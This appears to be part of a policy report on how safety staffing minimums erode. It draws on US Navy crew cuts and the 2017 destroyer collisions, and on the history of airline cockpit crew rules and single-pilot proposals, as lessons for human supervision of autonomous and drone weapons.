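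Between 2001 and 2009, the average number of enlisted sailors officially required on a destroyer fell from 324 to 259, and the number assigned fell from 290 to 240. Crews shrank by 50 sailors, yet they rose from 90 to 93 percent of the requirement. The Navy could make these cuts without waiving its rule on crew size because it controlled the formula behind the requirement. Such a rule protects staffing only if the people who want to cut staff cannot change the formula.

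### What sailors actually worked

A 2014 Navy study found that sailors at sea were on duty 108 hours a week, instead of the 81 the Navy had planned for. This left them 60 hours a week, or about eight and a half hours a day, for sleep and everything else. Productive work took up 90 of the hours on duty, instead of the planned 70. *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton 2017), a GAO director's testimony to the Senate after the collisions, cited the study as evidence of overwork.

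In *SecNav Questions Reports of 100-Hour Work Weeks for Sailors* (2017), Richard Spencer, then Navy secretary, doubted the reports because sailors had recorded their own hours and might have counted meals as work. That is a fair criticism of the exact figure, but the Navy's next study also implied that crews were too small. After reassessing the working week in 2018, the Navy raised a destroyer's required crew by 32 people.

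The crew cuts may not have saved money. According to Pendleton, average annual maintenance costs per destroyer rose by $9.3 million between the start of optimal manning and 2015, far more than the Navy saved on personnel. GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) links the increase to the cuts less firmly, because ships were also deploying for longer and GAO could not separate the two effects.

The Navy had little warning from accident statistics. In 2010 sailors told GAO that smaller crews could lead to more mishaps, but GAO found no clear trend in serious mishaps on cruisers and destroyers from 2001 to 2009, because there were only a few each year. The Navy nevertheless concluded in 2010 that optimal manning had harmed its ships' readiness. It began restoring crews seven years before the collisions, but kept the 70-hour week.

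### Sailing with expired certifications

The Navy certifies crews for particular kinds of work, such as seamanship or air defence. In January 2015, 7 percent of these certifications had expired on the cruisers and destroyers based in Japan. By June 2017 the figure was 37 percent, and more than two-thirds of those had expired at least five months earlier.

The Navy's schedule for cruisers and destroyers based in Japan set aside no time for training, so crews trained when they could between other tasks. Those based in the United States were supposed to spend 26 percent of their schedule on training. The Navy's readiness manual still called for ships based overseas to maintain the highest standards of training and staffing, because they might have to fight at any time. In 2015 the Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to fix the schedules and reported that it had drawn up new ones, but in August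 2017 the new schedules for the ships in Japan were still under review.

The Navy let a ship with an expired certification sail if superiors approved a "risk assessment and mitigation plan," in which the ship's officers explained how they would make up for the lapse. This was in effect a waiver, and the officers who granted it also had to meet the demand for ships at sea. The Deputy Secretary of Defense has a similar conflict of interest when deciding whether to waive senior review of an urgently needed autonomous weapon.

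Each approval could be sensible, since a good crew still knows how to navigate just after its certificate expires. But a dangerous waiver usually looks safe afterwards. Suppose lapsed training doubles a ship's annual risk of a serious collision from 0.5 percent to 1 percent. Ten such ships would still have about a 60 percent chance of going five years without such a collision, and their commanders could reasonably think the plans were working. After the two collisions, the Navy cancelled the plans it had approved.

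The Navy reduced crews to cut personnel costs, but the certifications lapsed because commanders wanted ships at sea. The fleet had shrunk by 17 percent since 1998, while the number of ships deployed overseas had stayed at about 100. A larger personnel budget would have eased the crews' workload but would not have given them time to train.

### The Fitzgerald

At about 1:30 a.m. on 17 June 2017, the Fitzgerald was heading south from its base at Yokosuka at 22 knots, with 315 people on board. The ACX Crystal, a container ship with a crew of 20, was approaching from starboard, so the Fitzgerald had to give way.

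The destroyer's bridge crew had seen the Crystal at least 20 minutes before the collision, according to Ocean Navigator, and a senior officer thought it would pass about 1,500 yards away. Neither ship radioed the other. The officer in charge of the bridge did not call the captain, although Navy procedures required it. Both ships tried to turn only seconds before the impact, which killed seven sailors.

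The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* lists the failure of the destroyer's bridge team to act early first among the causes. It also criticises poor cooperation between the bridge and the ship's combat information centre, the captain's planning, and the Navy's oversight of schedules, training and fatigue. The Crystal's watch officer also reacted too late. The Navy's own findings, in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017), describe an avoidable accident that followed from many smaller errors.

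The rule on calling the captain depended on a less experienced officer recognising the danger, as did the rule on waking senior officers in Kandahar during the Uruzgan strike.

### The McCain

Two months later, before dawn on 21 August, the McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait. The helmsman was controlling both steering and speed. The captain ordered a second sailor to take over speed at the next console, the lee helm.

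During the handover, someone transferred the steering to the lee helm as well. NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) explains that this was possible because the crew was using a backup mode that removed a safeguard against accidental transfers. The helmsman thought the steering had failed, but it was working throughout.

The handover had also separated the controls for the two propellers. When the sailor at the lee helm tried to slow the ship, only one propeller slowed, and the McCain turned faster towards the tanker. The crew passed steering control between the bridge and an emergency station near the stern, and this briefly moved the rudder in the wrong direction. The ships collided at 5:24. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

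### Four causes that are easy to confuse

Understaffing is the hardest cause to establish. Navy Times' *Navy masking extent of manning shortfalls in the surface fleet* (2021) reports that the Fitzgerald had been short of quartermasters, who specialise in navigation, for some time. The McCain had borrowed sailors from other ships to steer, and they had no training on its controls. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024) states that crew shortages contributed to both collisions, but the NTSB's summaries of the causes do not mention crew size.

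The crew shortages mattered mainly because ships lacked people with the right skills and the remaining sailors had more work. Neither collision happened because there was nobody to keep watch. Optimal manning had removed lookouts years earlier, and the Navy found that the Fitzgerald's lookouts were watching only the port side, but the bridge crew already knew that the Crystal was there. The McCain had at least 15 people on its bridge, while the Alnic had a total crew of 24.

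The evidence on fatigue is stronger. According to Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019), the sailor at the McCain's lee helm had not slept the night before, and the 14 others on the bridge had averaged 4.9 hours of rest in the previous 24. The Fitzgerald's bridge team had also slept very little. A larger crew might have been better rested, but the existing crew might also have been better rested with a better timetable, since the McCain's rotating watches meant that people slept at different times each day.

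Training was the NTSB's main concern on the McCain. Some of the crew did not understand how the steering worked, and their training had not ensured that they could transfer control between consoles. In 2003 the Navy had replaced a six-month course for new officers with computer discs to study on board, which officials said saved about $50 million a year. Leaders on the ships that GAO visited in 2010 said these officers needed more teaching from colleagues when they arrived, and that smaller crews had fewer people to teach them.

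The fourth cause, the steering controls, applies only to the McCain. The NTSB found that the touchscreen design made the crew's errors more likely, and the written procedures did not explain how to transfer control. A rested crew could also have made the first mistake, but would have had a better chance of noticing that the propellers were running at different speeds.

The captain's order was a sensible response to one person having too much to do. But dividing the job created a new task, the handover, which the crew did badly in one of the busiest waterways in the world. A force that plans to relieve an overloaded drone operator by passing half the drones to a colleague would need to practise that handover under pressure.

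### Who paid for the mistakes

The Navy removed the commander of the Seventh Fleet and the captains and seconds-in-command of both ships (The Washington Times, 2021). The McCain's captain and the officer who had been in charge of the Fitzgerald's bridge pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty at courts-martial in 2018. The Navy at first accused the Fitzgerald's captain of negligent homicide but dropped the criminal case in 2019 and issued a letter of censure instead.

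These penalties, unlike the aftermath of the Kabul strike, support the view that commanders answer for errors. But the Navy had changed the crew formula 15 years before the collisions, and no official appears to have faced a similar penalty for that decision. An official who cuts staff can expect to have left the job long before anyone is hurt, so penalties for commanders did little to discourage the cuts.

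### New crew sizes and rest rules

The reassessment added 32 people to a destroyer's required crew and raised a cruiser's by about 7 percent. Its revised instructions require analysts to count work in port.

In November 2017 the Navy issued its first policy on managing fatigue across the surface fleet. Captains were to use watch schedules that let people sleep at the same time every day. They were also to allow at least seven hours of sleep and limit work to eight continuous hours and 12 hours a day.

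Practice changed much less than the policy. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) estimates from a survey that only 14 percent of officers in critical watch positions got at least seven hours of sleep on their latest deployment, while 67 percent got five hours or less. About 88 percent worked on ships that did not keep to the 12-hour limit. The estimates come from 143 officers' answers and could be off by up to ten percentage points, but a much larger Navy survey found an average of 5.4 hours of sleep.

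Most ships adopted the new watch schedules, which cost little. They struggled to meet the sleep and work limits, which require either more people or less work. In December 2020 the Navy raised the sleep minimum to seven and a half hours and told captains to follow the guidelines, but it also dropped the limit on continuous work. Most officers were already sleeping less than the old minimum, so raising it would not by itself give them more sleep.

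The NTSB wanted the Navy to adopt the international rest standards for merchant sailors, which require at least 77 hours of rest a week. The crews in the Navy's 2014 study had at most 60 hours. The international standards would be a firmer minimum because the Navy did not write them, much as regulators outside the airlines set the rules on cockpit crews.

### The duty to tell Congress

In December 2019 Congress passed a law, titled *Notifications on manning of afloat naval forces* in the U.S. Code, that requires the Navy to report every quarter on each ship that was short of sailors for more than 14 days. One measure, "fill", compares the number of sailors on a ship with the number it should have, and its threshold is 90 percent. The other, "fit", also accounts for their skills and experience, and its threshold is 87 percent.

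A report on a crew shortage must name the ship, explain the shortage and give a date for ending it. The Navy may count a senior sailor as filling a junior post but not the reverse. An understaffed ship can still sail, but since October 2025 a shortage on any surface combatant the law covers, such as a cruiser or destroyer, generally bars the Navy from assigning a second crew to any of these ships for the next 12 months. This penalty makes the law stronger than the duty to notify Congress of waivers for autonomous weapons.

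Whether a crew meets the 90 percent threshold can depend on whether it is measured against the number of sailors the ship requires or the number of posts the Navy has funded. In September 2020 the average surface ship had 85 percent of the enlisted sailors it required, down from 92 percent in October 2016, but 93 percent of those for whom the Navy had funded posts. The Navy tracked its crews against funded posts until early 2021. The law refers to both measures.

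Part of that decline came from more realistic estimates of how many sailors ships needed. By GAO's figures, the average ship's enlisted requirement rose by about 30 people over those four years, while the number on board fell by about 15. The higher requirement therefore accounted for two-thirds of the growth in the gap. The other third was a loss of sailors at a time when the Navy was supposed to be rebuilding its crews.

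No later fleet-wide percentage appears to be public. GAO's 2024 audit found that the Navy's calculations still counted some junior sailors as filling senior posts, which made crews look more experienced than they were, so a new percentage could be misleading. The Navy rejected three of the audit's 11 recommendations. It could also still waive a sailor's formal training and have them learn the job at sea.

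Recruitment has since improved. Ceder (2026), in *Navy hits 45,000 recruits three months ahead of schedule*, reports that the Navy met its annual goal early for the second year running. New recruits can fill empty positions within months, but they need years to replace experienced petty officers. Meanwhile, the demand that wore out crews in 2017 has returned. Nieberg and Roza (2026), in *Acting Navy Secretary says longer deployments are ‘because’ there aren’t enough ships*, report that recent deployments have averaged closer to a year than to the Navy's seven-month target.

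### How far the comparison with weapons goes

The Navy's experience supports much of the erosion argument. Its safety rules stayed in force, but they did not stop officials from recalculating the crews that ships needed or commanders from excusing expired certifications. The strongest reforms came only after 17 deaths. Nobody had to intend that result, since the people who saved money on crews in 2002 were not the ones who sent ships to sea without current certifications in 2017.

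A military that let supervision of its weapons decline in this way might correct the problem more slowly than the Navy did. The collisions were impossible to miss because they killed the Navy's own sailors, badly damaged expensive ships and brought in an outside investigator. The victims of a mistaken drone strike are usually foreigners, and the military may never learn of its mistake. Congress might not have written staffing percentages into law if the Navy could have disputed that the collisions happened.

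Steering a ship is also a different job from deciding whom to attack. The Fitzgerald's crew needed to judge another ship's course, not whether the people on board were fighters. A tired crew's navigation mistakes therefore do not show how often a tired operator would approve a bad target.

The same crews also operate the ships' weapons. The expired certifications in Japan included air warfare, the skill a destroyer's crew needs to shoot down attacking aircraft and missiles without hitting an airliner. GAO's sleep survey included tactical action officers, who are in charge of a ship's combat systems. Nobody has linked a wrongful attack to their lack of sleep, but according to the Navy's fatigue policy, decision-making declines rapidly after 18 hours awake.

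## Airline cockpits from three pilots to two, and the proposal for one

The Navy decides its own crew sizes, but airlines and aircraft manufacturers must meet a minimum cockpit crew set by government regulators. A manufacturer that wants a smaller crew has to show that the remaining people can do the work. Under this system the industry removed the flight engineer, who sat behind the two pilots and managed the engines, fuel and other systems. Manufacturers have since proposed leaving one pilot alone at the controls for hours at a time, but regulators have so far not allowed it.

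### A workload test and a fixed number

American law sets the crew in two steps, the first of which concerns the aircraft's design. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Minimum flight crew* (2014) requires a crew "sufficient for safe operation", considering each member's workload, how easily they can reach and use the controls, and the kind of flying the aircraft will do. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix D to Part 25* lists six functions for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to consider:

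- controlling the flight path
- avoiding collisions
- navigating
- communicating
- operating and monitoring the engines and other systems
- making command decisions

The appendix also lists factors that affect the workload, including the chance that one pilot becomes incapacitated on an aircraft that needs two.

This test does not specify a number of people or limit utilisation, so a manufacturer could in principle pass it with one pilot. The second step prevents that. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Composition of flight crew* requires airlines to have at least two pilots on every flight, and one person doing two licensed jobs at once does not count as two people. Smaller operators need a second pilot on aircraft with ten or more passenger seats, according to eCFR's *Composition of flight crew*. The European rule is similar.

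The FAA also treats a smaller crew as a change that needs its own demonstration. Its guidance for manufacturers, *AC 25.1523-1* (1993), covers modifications that reduce the crew of an already approved aircraft and design changes that would substantially increase any crew member's workload. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has no equivalent provision.

### The fight over the third seat

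The minimum crew has gone up as well as down. In 1947 President Truman ordered an inquiry after a series of accidents involving four-engine airliners. The next year, the government required a flight engineer on every airliner with a certified take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. Most manufacturers and the airlines' trade association had opposed adding a third person.

Anyone could check an aircraft's weight, but weight was a poor measure of the crew's workload. In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with the workload criteria and approved the twin-engine DC-9 for two pilots. According to the erosion argument, a rule without a number will give way first, and the third seat did become vulnerable once the weight limit was gone. But the pilots' unions fought its removal for the next 16 years.

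Much of the dispute over crew size was about the Boeing 737, which the FAA approved for two pilots in 1967. United Airlines' pilots wanted three, and in 1970 arbitrators required three for the length of the next union contract. Pilots at another airline, Wien, went on strike in 1977 when the company cut its 737 crews to two, and accepted the smaller crew in 1979. By 1981 only two American airlines still flew the 737 with three. Unions had therefore kept some crews above the legal minimum for more than a decade, but only where they could get a contract that required it.

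Airlines wanted to save the third crew member's salary, and the unions wanted to protect jobs. Those interests do not show that either side was wrong about safety. By 1981 there was enough experience with two-person and three-person cockpits to compare them.

### What the 1981 task force found

In August 1980 the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a larger DC-9 with more automation, to fly with two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, objected, and in March 1981 President Reagan appointed a task force as part of an agreement that averted a walkout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*. The task force had 120 days to complete its work. Its members were a former head of the FAA, the chief of aircraft operations at a NASA research centre, and the Air Force's inspector general.

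*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) concluded that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify a third. The task force's staff had examined 230 accidents to American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had listed the crew as a cause or factor in 74.

| Crew-related accidents | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
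|---|---|---|
| Per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews had a lower accident rate than three-person crews per departure, but a higher one per flight hour. The rates imply that two-person crews' flights averaged about 55 minutes, compared with an hour and 48 minutes for three-person crews. The task force considered departures the fairer measure because most accidents happen near airports.

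The difference per departure was not statistically significant. The published rates imply only about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three, too few to rule out a 20 percent difference in either direction. The task force was right that the accident record did not favour either crew size, but its judgment that two-person crews were "at least as safe" goes slightly beyond the data.

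Some of the other evidence favoured a third person. Two-person crews appeared to file significantly more reports of straying from their assigned altitude. In near misses that three-person crews reported and had time to avoid, the third person saw the other aircraft first 37 percent of the time, despite having the worst view. The task force gave these reports little weight because pilots filed them voluntarily and nobody verified them. It also found that the extra altitude errors had not led to more accidents or violations.

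The manufacturer and the FAA had also tested the crew's workload over more than 1,000 flight hours, and the FAA took part in about 40 percent of them. In one part, crews flew a simulated airline schedule for three days in a row, day and night, in heavy traffic, with equipment failures and a pilot pretending to be incapacitated. The crews were company and government pilots, not ordinary airline pilots, and ALPA pointed out that they had made many errors even though their workload never became high.

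There was no generally accepted way to measure mental workload, so the task force relied heavily on pilots' opinions. It noticed that pilots tended to prefer whichever crew size they were used to, which weakens that evidence. But the case for two pilots also rested on the record of two-person jets, which had by then made more than 19 million departures over 14 years. No comparable record exists for armed drones when each operator controls several.

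ALPA lost, and two pilots became the normal crew even on very large airliners. Flying has become much safer since then. Training, navigation and collision-warning systems improved over the same years, so this does not prove that removing the engineer helped, but the feared decline in safety did not happen. ALPA now campaigns under the slogan "Safety Starts with Two" (*Two Pilots on the Flight Deck Keep the Skies Safe*).

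### One pilot awake over the ocean

The 1981 task force approved two-person crews for long-range aircraft on the condition that particularly long flights, such as those over eight hours, carry relief crews. The current proposals would reduce the number of these extra pilots.

Aircraft manufacturers presented two ideas to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In "extended minimum-crew operations", both pilots would handle take-off and landing, but one would sleep for part of the cruise while the other flew alone. "Single-pilot operations", a later step, would have only one pilot for the whole flight.

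Flying a long route with two pilots instead of three would cut the number of pilots needed by a third, but only if regulators let two pilots stay on duty longer because they can rest on board. The European Cockpit Association, which represents European pilots' unions, says the first proposal is meant to extend these duty limits. ALPA's *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical* accuses supporters of single-pilot flight of gambling with safety to cut costs.

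EASA commissioned a study of the proposals from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) expected no savings from having one pilot in cruise, only extra spending on automation, procedures and training, assuming that the duty limits stayed as they are. Airlines would therefore have little financial reason to adopt the idea under the current limits, which suggests that the unions are right that the savings would come from changing them.

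### What happened to pilots who flew alone

The study included two simulator experiments. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes how nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich through two emergencies, a passenger's worsening illness and the loss of two hydraulic systems. In each case the captain had left the cockpit to rest, and the first officer had to decide when to call for help.

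Most of the first officers coped. But after the hydraulic failures, three of the nine rated their mental workload between 8 and 10 on a ten-point scale, which the researchers took as a sign that they were close to their limit. Another gave ratings near zero for the same emergency. An average would have hidden the three who were struggling, so testers of armed drones have good reason to report the worst results as well as the typical ones.

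One first officer accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first failure, and noticed only because this set off another warning. In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer diverted the flight without waiting for the captain to return and recover. Four of those crews changed the choice of airport once the captain was back on duty, so the second pilot's check altered the outcome in a substantial share of the runs. It would be useful to know how often a second person's check changes the decisions of officers who approve targets.

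Under the test procedure, a returning captain had to wait 15 minutes before helping, to allow for grogginess after sleep. In 11 of the 18 runs, the captain did not fully comply. Few captains would sit and watch a colleague deal with a failing aircraft, and the result shows how easily people abandon a safeguard that requires them to do nothing in an emergency. The captains had not actually slept, so the experiment could not show how well they would have performed after waking.

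*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes the second experiment, in which pilots did sleep. Five crews reported to an Airbus A320 simulator in Germany at three in the morning. The pilots who flew alone were more tired and more bored while alone than before or after. In three crews, the researchers cut the rest period short and started an engine fire three minutes later. These crews reacted as fast as the two whose rest had ended normally, but one of the three woken pilots felt unfit to act, and the captain had to handle the fire alone.

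The experiments can reveal problems, but five crews are far too few to show that sudden waking is safe, and nine are too few to estimate how often lone pilots make mistakes. The researchers had wanted ten crews for the sleep experiment but had difficulty recruiting them.

### The second pilot's hidden work

The final report by Rutten and colleagues combines these results with earlier research, and much of it concerns what a second pilot does without appearing busy, such as noticing that a colleague is ill. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took 90 seconds on average to detect that the other pilot was subtly incapacitated. If a flight attendant looked in every 15 minutes instead, a pilot who fell ill at a random moment would wait seven and a half minutes on average for the next check, and the attendant might miss the subtler signs. Cargo flights may have no attendants at all. The researchers found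 no monitoring equipment as good as a second pilot in the cockpit.

They also found no adequate replacement for cross-checking, in which each pilot looks for mistakes in the other's actions and decisions. Software can check some predictable tasks, but a lone pilot has to review their own judgment on the rest. Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully, so a sleeping pilot would have to wake and put on a mask in that time.

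Toilet breaks would be a problem for a lone pilot, who would have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours. Healthy pilots average a little over two hours between visits.

A workload study that counted only button presses and radio calls would miss most of this. A second pilot may do little during cruise that such a study would count, and still be essential. The same could be true of a second person watching a drone's video. Cutting that post looks like an easy saving, but the second person may be needed when the first misreads the scene.

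The two-pilot rule does not guarantee two alert pilots. European rules already allow one pilot to take a short nap in the cockpit, with up to 45 minutes of rest and 20 minutes to recover. In a survey for the study, many pilots described falling asleep on duty or seeing a colleague do so. Supervision by two tired pilots can also be nominal. The rule is valuable because it ensures that there is a second person to wake, but limits on working hours are also needed to keep pilots alert.

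### Why regulators have kept two pilots

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently show that one pilot in cruise is as safe as two, but they did not conclude that the idea is dangerous. They could not judge how well some of the systems meant to support the lone pilot would work, because manufacturers had not given them the details.

This was enough to stop the proposal because the burden of proof was on the manufacturers. In 2025 they had to show equivalent safety before airlines could try the new arrangement with passengers, so missing information counted against them. The lack of a good measure of mental workload had not prevented approval in 1981, because two-person jets already had a long safety record.

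EASA accepted the result, which it said matched its expectations. It now wants manufacturers to develop better cockpit technology and use it with two pilots first. A "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness might eventually support new ways of operating, but only after data from normal two-pilot flights show that it improves safety. Dubois, in *EASA-Commissioned Report Renews Single-Pilot Operations Debate*, saw a change in the agency's position.

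The proposal could return. AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) called the decision a temporary pause and predicted that Airbus would continue its research. FLYER reported that the European Cockpit Association also thought the idea had stalled only for now. In the United States, the two-pilot rule was still in force in 2026, and ALPA belongs to an international coalition that wants to keep it. NASA and the FAA have compared two-pilot, reduced-crew and single-pilot flying. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they wanted to find automation that could help two-pilot crews and perhaps eventually allow smaller ones. ALPA's summary of an FAA and NASA study stresses that single pilots had an unacceptable workload and used checklists less.

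AFM gives union opposition as a reason for the European pause, and that opposition may well have influenced the timing. But the unions opposed the DC-9-80 at least as strongly and lost, and the clearest difference between the two cases is the evidence.

### What makes a crew minimum hold

Several things protect the two-pilot rule, and American weapons programmes have few of them.

The most important safeguard in aviation is probably a regulator that neither builds nor operates the aircraft. The FAA can be pressured, and EASA took up the single-pilot proposals at the manufacturers' request, but neither agency saves money when airlines fly with fewer pilots. In the Pentagon, the officials who review autonomous weapons belong to the department that wants to use them. Its operational testing office, which has shrunk, is the closest it has to an independent examiner, but that office can't set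 a minimum crew.

An outside regulator also controls exceptions to its rules. When the FAA approved the DC-9-80, it allowed 32 exceptions and one exemption from its current design standards, on matters such as fasteners and fuel jettisoning, but none concerned the crew. An airline that runs short of pilots cannot decide on its own to fly with one pilot, whereas a commander who runs short of drone operators can usually assign each of them more drones without asking anyone.

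A required number of pilots makes violations easy to see, because a missing pilot is obvious to the airline, the other pilot and any inspector. The Air Force has a required number for its Reaper crews, but the Pentagon's directive has none. Such a number can be wrong, as the 80,000-pound limit was, so it needs to be based on a workload test and have a public procedure for changing it. Drones would also need different numbers for different missions, which makes the rule harder to write than "two pilots".

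Published tests let opponents find weaknesses. ALPA could attack the DC-9-80 trials because it had seen the pilots' daily logs, and anyone can read how many captains broke the 15-minute rule in Munich. The Pentagon keeps most weapons reviews secret, and it has a better reason than an airline would, because an enemy who knew that an operator could handle only four simultaneous attacks might try to make the operator handle five. But the department could give the results to an independent examiner and the congressional committees without publishing them.

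Pilots can also refuse to work, which American service members cannot lawfully do as a group. The threat of a strike helped produce the 1981 inquiry, and strong contracts delayed smaller crews at some airlines. Unions are not neutral judges of how many of their members an employer needs, but they were useful, mainly because they forced manufacturers and regulators to defend their evidence in public.

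Finally, the people who would suffer from a bad decision are on board. Pilots die in the same crash as their passengers, and the task force noted that airline executives and their families fly too. A drone operator is usually far from the people a mistaken strike kills, and those people have no say in the operator's workload. Sharing the danger is not enough by itself, since the Navy's sailors shared it fully in 2017. But unlike those sailors, who could not refuse to sail, passengers can avoid an airline they do not trust.

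A serious objection to copying the airline system is that a rigid minimum number of operators could lead to deaths in a way that the two-pilot rule rarely does. An airline without a second pilot can cancel the flight and lose some money, but a commander who keeps drones on the ground for lack of operators may lose soldiers. The answer may be to let commanders go below the minimum in an emergency, provided that they record it and someone outside their chain of command reviews the decision soon afterwards. Without those conditions, the emergency staffing level could become the normal one.

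EASA's approach of requiring proof before crews are cut would be easier to adopt than a new regulator. Suppose new software is meant to let an operator supervise 12 drones instead of four. The force could introduce it while keeping the limit at four, and record how often operators still catch bad targets the software proposes. If they regularly do, the force should not triple their workload. During the trial, it would have to pay for three times as many operators as it would need at 12 drones each, but it would learn what they contribute before cutting their jobs.
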